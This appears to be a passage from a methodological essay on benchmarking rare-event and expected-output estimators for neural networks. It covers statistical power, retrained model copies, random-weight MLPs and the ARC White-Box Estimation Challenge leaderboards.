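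The comparison of GA-AMLS and QLD may already show such a quirk. In Parulekar and Liu's results with α = 1.5, GA-AMLS leads by 50 points on the one-layer model, 3 on the two-layer model and 19 on the four-layer model. With α = 2, QLD's average loss is 8 on the one-layer model, 2,017 on the two-layer model and 857 on the four-layer model. This particular two-layer network is probably unusual, mainly in how it responds to hexadecimal strings, since it would be odd for two layers to be a uniquely difficult depth. A second two-layer network might give quite different results.

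### The depth claim

The main claim about model size in the 2024 results is that MHIS does better than ITGIS on larger models. In the paired comparison, ITGIS's average loss minus MHIS's rose from −0.18 on the one-layer model to 0.44 on the four-layer model, a shift of 0.63 (calculated before rounding). The standard error of that shift is about 0.39, so t is about 1.6, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 1.6. Confirming a shift of this size would take about 24 distributions, by the sample-size formula used above for the gaps between estimators.

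Even then, the result would apply only to these networks. The test would run all 24 distributions through the same one-layer model and the same four-layer model, so it could show that MHIS does relatively better on one than on the other, but not that depth is the reason. The two-layer model's result falling in between is only weak evidence for depth, because three networks would line up in this order one time in six by chance if depth had no effect.

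The 2026 losses show the same trend. As the models get deeper, ITGIS's loss minus MHIS's goes from −231 to −10 to 327 with α = 1.5, and it also rises steadily with α = 2. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the Itakura–Saito loss or on the calibration fit. But Parulekar and Liu used the same algorithms, temperatures and networks, so any quirk of the four-layer model would affect both papers.

Tuning could also explain some of the shift, since ITGIS's temperature for hexadecimal strings on the four-layer model was the highest that Wu and Hilton tried. Testers could try higher temperatures without a new reference run.

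### Retrained copies

The missing control is a set of networks with the same depth and training data but different random starting weights. Nobody has measured how much the average gap between ITGIS and MHIS varies when a model is retrained, but suppose its standard deviation is 0.3. The difference between two networks would then have a standard deviation of 0.42 even if depth had no effect, so a shift of 0.63 would be unremarkable. With five copies at each depth, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of 0.19, and the same shift would be hard to attribute to chance.

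Testers can also avoid any assumption about the spread by ranking the copies. If depth has no effect, the probability that every four-layer copy favours MHIS more than every one-layer copy is 1 in 20 with three copies at each depth and 1 in 70 with four. An equally clear result in the opposite direction would also be surprising, so testers should double these probabilities, to 1 in 10 and 1 in 35. Four copies at each depth is therefore the smallest number that could give a significant result at the 5 per cent level.

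The testbed already has one network at each of these depths, so this design needs six more. With eight distributions each, they would require 48 reference runs, twice as many as the whole testbed. Making these runs a third as long would cut the extra compute to two thirds of what the testbed's runs used. Each copy would also need its own targets. It would need its own temperatures too, because settings tuned on the original networks might suit it less well.

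Retrained copies of the models would show whether differences between them come from depth or chance, but not whether the results hold for wider models or other training data. Training enough networks to test those as well would quickly take a lot of compute.

### Networks with random weights

Skipping the training takes much less compute. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) test estimators on multilayer perceptrons with random weights. (Gabriel Wu, who wrote the 2024 paper with Hilton, is a different person.) A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network in which each hidden layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then, usually, replaces every negative result with zero. Wu and colleagues draw both the weights and the inputs from bell curves.

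The estimator takes the weights of one network and predicts its average output without running any inputs through it. It starts from the known input distribution and calculates the means and covariances of the activations layer by layer. It can also track higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues varied the width from 4 to 256 and the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12. They averaged the errors over five random seeds, each giving a new set of weights, and computed the reference values from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs per network. To vary the depth, they stopped the same network after different numbers of layers, so random variation in the early layers' weights affected the shallow and deep versions alike. Stopping early wouldn't work as well for language models, because training adapts each layer to those that follow it.

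In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the cumulant-tracking method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. Greater width had the opposite effect. For a version that tracks cumulants up to the third, doubling the width of an already wide network cuts the squared error to about an eighth. "Larger" is therefore too vague a criterion for choosing testbed models. The three language models differ only in depth, so testing on them can't show the effect of width.

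### Rare events in random networks

To test estimators on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last step of each network with a threshold that outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. This event is common in some random networks and very rare in others, so drawing more networks produces targets at many levels of rarity. They used 205 seeds for networks with four hidden layers of width 256, and grouped the results into seven probability ranges, each covering a factor of ten.

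They compared their cumulant method with sampling at a similar compute budget, which allowed 5,695 samples. At a probability of 1 in 5,695, sampling has a relative error of about 100 per cent, the same as always guessing zero. At a probability 100 times lower, its relative error is about 1,000 per cent, because a single success gives an estimate 100 times too high. The cumulant method's error there is below 30 per cent, which sampling would need over six million samples to match. The advantage over sampling grows as events get rarer. The cumulant method outperforms sampling and three other baselines down to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1 in 5,695.

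Such a weak baseline makes the improvement look larger than it is. If the probabilities are evenly spread on a log scale within a range, the best constant guess for that range has a relative error of 54 per cent. An error of 30 per cent is clearly better, especially since the estimator isn't given the range, but the advantage is much smaller than the comparison with sampling suggests. The error measure also penalises underestimates only lightly. An estimate of zero counts as a 100 per cent error, whereas its Itakura–Saito loss would be infinite.

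### A contest on random networks

The Alignment Research Center has used the same kind of network in a public contest run with the competition platform AIcrowd. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, each entry is a program that receives a network's weights and predicts the average activation of every neuron. The contest is a useful example of how to rank many methods on randomly drawn networks, though it doesn't test estimates of rare outputs. The main score, where lower is better, is the squared error on the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, which is counted as at least 10 per cent.

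Each submission in Phase 1, which closed in August 2026, ran on 50 public and 50 private networks, but the public leaderboard used only the public ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the participant marius_binner (2026) pointed out a submission that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, and asked whether entrants could tailor their programs to the public set. The organisers replied that only a rerun on newly generated networks would decide the prizes, and that they would use statistical analysis to choose how many networks they needed to separate close entries. The rules call for more networks if the leading entries are still too close.

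In the contest, anyone can generate a new network by changing the random seed. The test set of a language model testbed is harder to renew, because new distributions need new reference runs.

The public scores were often too close for the leaderboard order to mean much. jamesrahenry (2026) reports in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* that two extraordinarily good entries disappeared when the organisers rescored the board, leaving a leader at 1.845 × 10⁻⁸. Most entries with published write-ups scored around 10⁻⁷ or worse. An entry at 1.34 × 10⁻⁷ was 32nd. *[Phase 1 write-up] Public #16 → #40 despite a better score* describes an entry that scored only 7 per cent worse than that, at 1.44 × 10⁻⁷, and was 40th. It had fallen to that rank even though its score had improved from 1.48 × 10⁻⁷.

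Whether 50 networks are enough to detect a 7 per cent difference between two entries depends on how much that difference varies from network to network. If its standard deviation is 20 per cent of the average score, reliably detecting a 7 per cent difference takes about 64 networks, and a 3 per cent difference about 350. The standard deviation could be larger. In skye_nygaard (2026), *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the entry's result on its best network was less than a quarter of its average. Another participant, whose work jamesrahenry summarises, found that rotating a fixed set of inputs could change the error on a single network by a factor of three to five. Repeated runs therefore matter more for this method than for GA-AMLS and QLD.

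By 10 September, Phase 2 had 139 ranked entries. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported placing tenth with a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. The error and computing figures in that post imply a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ for the leader and no higher than about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ for the next few. Scores further down were much closer together. A participant who had borrowed 504aldo's published code changed one constant, improved the score by 3.5 per cent and gained 14 places. This small improvement was real, because the change only reduced the computation and left the error the same to three digits. Another participant counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's program under other accounts, so a large field can contain far fewer distinct methods than entries.

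Submissions closed on 17 October, and a participant posted that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The scores above are provisional because they come from the public boards, and the rerun on new networks may have changed the rankings.

### How the shape of the networks changed the ranking

Between rounds, the organisers changed the width and depth of the networks, and different kinds of method took the lead:

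| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulant methods with learned corrections |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations on sampling |
| Phase 2, by September | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Analytic methods, including cumulant methods |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says that sampling methods had tended to do best in Phase 1, so the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to help cumulant methods compete. The change worked, and 504aldo estimates that analytic methods beat pure sampling by a factor of about 200 on the new networks. The public lead also passed from the participant ednacob to marius_binner, who had asked about overfitting in Phase 1.

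Wu and colleagues had already conjectured an error bound that depends on the model's shape. The squared error of their method, divided by the variance of the output, would be at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest cumulant tracked. With K = 3, moving from the Phase 1 shape to the Phase 2 shape would lower this bound by a factor of 8³, or 512. The actual errors need not fall by as much, but the formula correctly predicts which change of shape reduces them.

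Random networks can be used to map where the ranking changes. jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling at seven depths and five widths, using 48 networks for each combination in the deeper part of the grid. Sampling caught up before 24 layers at width 64, but took at least 48 layers at width 1,024. Phase 1's depth and width were almost exactly on the boundary, with a median ratio of the two methods' errors of 1.04 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38).

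Testing more networks of the Phase 1 shape would have measured that near-tie more precisely, but would not have revealed the large advantage of analytic methods in Phase 2. Changing the random seed only produces more networks of the same shape, so researchers have to choose which shapes to test. Similarly, retraining a one-layer language model any number of times would not show the effect of depth.

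### Learned behaviour or many networks

Reference values take far more computation for a language model than for a random network. The operation count that Parulekar and Liu give for ITGIS implies about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for one reference run on the two-layer language model. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports that each random network's reference values took about 15,000 times an entrant's budget, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The computation for one language model's eight reference runs could therefore produce reference values for nearly 3,000 random networks. AIcrowd released 1,100 networks for Phase 1 alone. Part of the difference arises because estimating an average activation takes fewer samples than estimating a probability near one in a billion.

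Random networks also come from a precisely defined population, unlike three language models chosen by hand. An average over 200 random networks estimates the average over all networks with the same shape and weight distribution, so its error bar has a clear meaning.

Random networks have no learned behaviour. They haven't learned that "York" often follows "New", or how to continue a pattern of letters and words. Their rare events come from unusual combinations of random numbers, and they have no hidden triggers created by training. Their bell-curve inputs are also very different from text.

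There is some evidence that results on random networks don't carry over to trained ones. Gabriel Wu's earlier layer-by-layer estimators, which resemble the simpler cumulant methods, did poorly on trained transformers. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's accuracy is guaranteed only for random weights. Both results count against choosing an estimator for a language model by its ranking on random networks, though neither rules out a better version for trained networks.

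The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* presents random networks as a first step. The Center hopes to find good estimators for them and then work out how to adapt those estimators at each stage of training. A testbed could similarly include several small language models trained from different seeds, each saved at a few points during training. Testing the estimators on every saved version would show whether the estimators' ranking changes during training, and whether it changes for every seed.

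However, a few trained copies would be more useful than thousands of random networks for testing the claim about MHIS and ITGIS. The proposed explanation is that deeper models learn to combine information from several tokens, and we can't test that on untrained networks.
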